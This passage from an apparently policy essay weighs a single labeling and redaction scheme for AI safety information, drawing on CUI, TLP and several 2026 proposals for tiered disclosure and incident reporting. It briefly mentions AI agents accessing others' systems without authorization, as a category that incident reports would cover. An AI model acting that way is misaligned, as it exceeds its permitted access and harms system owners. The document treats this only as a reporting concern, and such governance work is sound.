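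Developers also don't have to choose between publication and complete secrecy. For a finding with an expected harm of 5, publication produces a net loss of 2, and secrecy produces a net loss of 0.5. Suppose sharing the finding with trusted experts provides two-thirds of the benefit at a tenth of the risk. The net gain is then 1, which is the benefit of 2 minus 0.5 for expected harm and 0.5 for secrecy. Sharing the finding this way could be better than either alternative, but only if the experts can receive it.

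### The best case for one scheme

A single scheme would reduce over-restriction most clearly where people withhold information because they do not know the rules. Staff at the fusion center, for example, could not find out how widely to share a threat report. Similarly, an outside tester with documents from three AI developers may be bound by three confidentiality agreements, and a tester who is unsure what they allow is safest saying nothing.

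A common label can also mark information that people may share. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is labeled TLP:CLEAR, with a note explaining that disclosure is not limited. CUI has no equivalent label, and a document without a CUI marking may still be controlled. An AI scheme could include a "cleared for publication" label so that cautious employees would not have to guess whether they may share a document.

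Approval of categories could matter even more. At present, a company can call a passage "commercially sensitive" in a voluntary report without anyone else approving the reason. Under a shared scheme, it would have to use a category that reviewers had approved in public. They could define "commercially sensitive" narrowly or reject it. They would need more power than the National Archives has over CUI, since the Archives must accept any category with a valid legal basis.

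An AI scheme could also start with a baseline, which CUI never had. Few companies publish frontier risk reports, so researchers could count the redactions in every report before the scheme began. Independent reviewers could then read a sample of the redacted passages and judge how many the companies should have published. That would be far easier than sampling unclassified documents from the whole US government.

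### The best case against it

The same label could also make restriction a habit. The default matters because many people will not change it. CI-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol Designations* (2023), the rules of a group whose members share cyber intelligence, makes AMBER the default. That is reasonable for warnings about attacks, but if an AI developer used the same default for all its evaluation results, it would restrict the headline result before anyone had considered whether that result was dangerous.

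A common label would probably come with a common security standard, as CUI did for contractors. A university laboratory might be unable to afford a standard strict enough for the exploitable flaw, and would then lose access to the method as well. The developer might refuse to share the flaw under a standard that the laboratory could afford. Using several standards would solve this problem but complicate the scheme.

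The label would also let legislators exempt a broad range of information from public-records laws by naming a single term, as section 130f shows for CUI. A lobbyist who wanted to protect trade secrets could ask Congress to exempt "controlled AI safety information" and describe the request as a measure against bioterrorism. The exemption would then cover everything in the registry, including categories that officials added later.

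Combining different kinds of disclosure is another risk. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as interchangeable could produce mechanisms that suit none of them. In slides for a workshop that May, it describes sharing as continuous and in several directions, and reporting as formal notice to a designated authority. The Forum's member companies have an interest in keeping voluntary sharing away from regulators. The distinction is still a good one, because an engineer who wants to warn a rival quickly about a jailbreak should not have to complete a regulator's form first.

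Both cases are plausible because they assume different schemes. The favorable case requires a baseline, challenges, and reviewers who can reject categories, while the unfavorable case requires only a convenient label and a default. CUI's history suggests that the unfavorable case is easier to achieve, since the measures that standardized agencies' rules survived better than those meant to reduce restriction.

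### Where the comparison with CUI breaks down

A president could order every executive agency to adopt CUI, but nobody can order Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, the California legislature and the European Commission all to adopt a single scheme.

CUI had a smaller version of this problem. The Task Force pointed out that state, local, tribal, private and foreign partners had no general legal duty to meet the federal government's security standards and might not have the money to do so. It hoped they would adopt the rules anyway. Federal rules for criminal intelligence databases offered a precedent. They bind only databases funded under a 1968 crime-control law, but other police agencies have widely applied them, which shows that common rules can spread without compulsion.

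But police agencies do not compete for customers. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that a developer may not want to report its problems unless it is assured that its rivals will too. They propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it from others, and suggest a deposit that developers would get back gradually if they took part in good faith. In the model, losing the deposit would raise the private cost of withholding.

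Competition law is a further complication, because companies that exchange their plans may be breaking the law, unlike agencies that do so to coordinate policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's legal arrangements have to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules.

Sharing a report with more governments increases the risk of leaks and may also reduce what each government learns. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should pass to similar institutes abroad. If the two institutes share a company's secrets too widely, the company may stop giving them information it is not legally required to disclose. A scheme that automatically gave every participating government access to a report could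 therefore make the report less informative for all of them.

The most important difference is that the public can request an unmarked federal record under FOIA, while an AI company can keep an unmarked finding private by not publishing it. Better marking can reduce over-restriction by removing bad reasons to withhold, but much of the information that AI companies withhold has no marking to remove. To get that information released, governments need disclosure duties, such as those in California and the EU.

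### Existing proposals for shared tiers

Nobody appears to have proposed a full copy of CUI for AI safety information, but several researchers have designed parts of a shared scheme.

Kolt and colleagues divide information by subject. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds and deploys its models. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other participating developers and independent experts. They acknowledge that these subjects overlap, as their own biology examples show. An evaluation of a model's skill at designing experiments would go only to governments, while evidence that it could help create a dangerous pathogen would also go to other developers. The invented virus study could fit either description.

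Thurnherr proposes two questions for deciding what national institutes should share with each other: whether the information is proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information. If either is yes, they should normally keep it from the wider network, though they might share it with a trusted ally. Uncertain cases need individual judgment. Results from pre-release model tests belong in the most restricted group until the model is released, and then become an uncertain case.

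Thurnherr calls this a "red-amber-green" analysis. Its colors resemble those of TLP, but they help an institute decide whether to share something, whereas TLP's labels show recipients how far they can pass it on. An official who saw "amber" on a document might reasonably apply the wrong rule, much as readers at the Environmental Protection Agency could misread "SSI".

Two proposals from 2026 concentrate on making restrictions harder to abuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has four levels:

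| Level | What happens to the research material |
| --- | --- |
| L0 | The researchers publish it |
| L1 | They publish it with dangerous details redacted and record why |
| L2 | They give the sensitive parts to vetted outsiders |
| L3 | They announce the restriction now and release the material when the risk has fallen |

A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer would have to approve each restriction. Its members would describe who could misuse the material, estimate the harm, consider milder measures such as redaction, choose a level, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. They would sign a public log entry showing what kind of material they had withheld. Anyone who objected could ask for a second review by a committee with at least half its members new to the decision.

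This is the closest match to the model's justification, challenge and expiry. Outsiders without access to the material could object to a restriction, which CUI does not allow. However, the date only sets when the restriction is reconsidered, so the restriction would not end automatically. A committee for every restriction would also be expensive, and a developer with hundreds of sensitive test results might reasonably want to decide on whole categories at once.

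*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more original approach for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Researchers could keep their evidence secret, but they would have to make weaker claims. Those who published their evidence could make ordinary scientific claims. Those who showed it only to a confidential panel could make strong but qualified claims. Those who showed it to nobody could mention the result as context but not use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

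The proposal includes an invented paper with all three kinds of claim. A result from a public test gets full support. A result from 2,400 private prompts about biological and other weapons goes to the panel. The company's report that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation in incidents counts only as background.

This puts a company at a disadvantage if it chooses restriction, without requiring anyone to release dangerous details. Regulators could apply the same principle to the invented virus study. To get credit for reducing the risk from high to moderate, the developer would have to show someone independent how its safeguards performed.

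This approach has limits. The first panel would handle at most five papers per conference cycle, and a company could avoid the rule by publishing on its own website. The rule is also weaker when the secret result is alarming, because a company may be happy not to make a strong claim that its model is dangerous.

A developer's most effective restriction on an outside review may be to conceal that it took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible contract under which the developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. That would be a useful minimum, because readers could then ask why the developer had blocked the findings.

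Incident reports have a proposal of their own. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduces a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, whose contributors include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the proposed timetable:

- Members send the exchange a confidential report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate".
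- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

Members would have to report any AI system that accessed someone else's system without authorization, regardless of their intent. This would cover an incident like the Hugging Face hack, which California's law might not cover. The exchange would also use members' separate reports to produce shared security advice.

But "when appropriate" gives no clear rule for the public report, and the draft has no safe harbor to protect companies from legal consequences when they disclose mistakes. It also leaves existing legal duties in place, so a member could have to report the same incident to the exchange, California, New York and the AI Office.

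### Three ways to combine the rules

Full merger would mean one set of categories, handling rules and appeals for every participating company and government. An extreme version already exists for nuclear research, where some information is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment someone creates it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, though it argues that an agency would need authority from Congress. A born-secret rule for AI would make *k* zero in the model, because restriction would require no decision. Such a rule might be justified for a few designs for biological weapons, but it would be a terrible default for evaluation results.

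A milder merger could copy CUI's structure and add the checks it lacks. California, New York and the EU would still have to amend their laws, and settling disputes between governments would probably require a treaty. CUI involved only one government, and it still took eight years to get from the first memorandum to a detailed rule.

A common vocabulary would leave those laws alone, so California and the EU could each still apply their own grounds for redaction. Every restricted passage would carry the same five pieces of information: who may see it, why, who decided, when they will reconsider, and whom to contact. In the virus study, the label for the flaw might read "affected developers and security agencies; misuse risk; safety director; March 1 or when fixed", followed by a contact address. Readers could then see when California and the EU were treating the same passage differently.

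Testing a single scheme would be relatively cheap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on an expert workshop and interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society. Among its priorities, clearer terminology ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness, while information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from other recommendations. The paper warns against standardizing too early, because some disagreements about words are really disagreements about substance. "Safety" in a redaction label could mean preventing terrorism or slowing down AI development, and a shared definition would not settle whether slowing down AI development is a good reason for secrecy.

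The Frontier Model Forum has made a modest start. Its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum wants its practices to work alongside new incident-reporting systems. Governments and independent reviewers would also need a say in the vocabulary, since companies might otherwise choose words that make their own restrictions sound necessary.

Mutual recognition would go further. If one authority accepted a redaction, the others would too, so the developer would not have to justify it three times. This would work well for the exploitable flaw, because all three laws allow developers to withhold it from the public.

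Recognizing redactions across jurisdictions would work badly for plans for a future product, which a company can redact more easily in the EU than in California. If California had to accept every redaction valid in the EU, companies could avoid its stricter rule. Recognition should therefore cover only the grounds that all participants share, such as public safety and cybersecurity.

It should also require someone independent to have read the redacted text. The AI Office can currently do this, but California officials normally cannot. The AI Office might be able to confirm to California that a redaction was justified without sending the passage, though EU confidentiality rules could restrict even that.

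| Option | Effect on the virus study | What it would require | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full merger | One decision about each part, binding everywhere | New laws and a shared body for appeals | One bad category or exemption restricts information everywhere |
| Common vocabulary | Each law still applies, but every copy explains its restrictions in the same way | Agreement on a few terms | Companies follow the format and give vague reasons |
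| Mutual recognition | One review settles whether the developer can hide the flaw | Agreements between regulators, and an independent reader | The most permissive regulator sets the standard |

Governments could adopt the shared vocabulary first and use it to find out where their decisions agree. If California and the EU accepted the same cybersecurity redactions year after year, mutual recognition of those redactions would mainly change the paperwork. If they often disagreed, merging their schemes would force one of them to accept restrictions it had rejected, or to publish information it considered dangerous.
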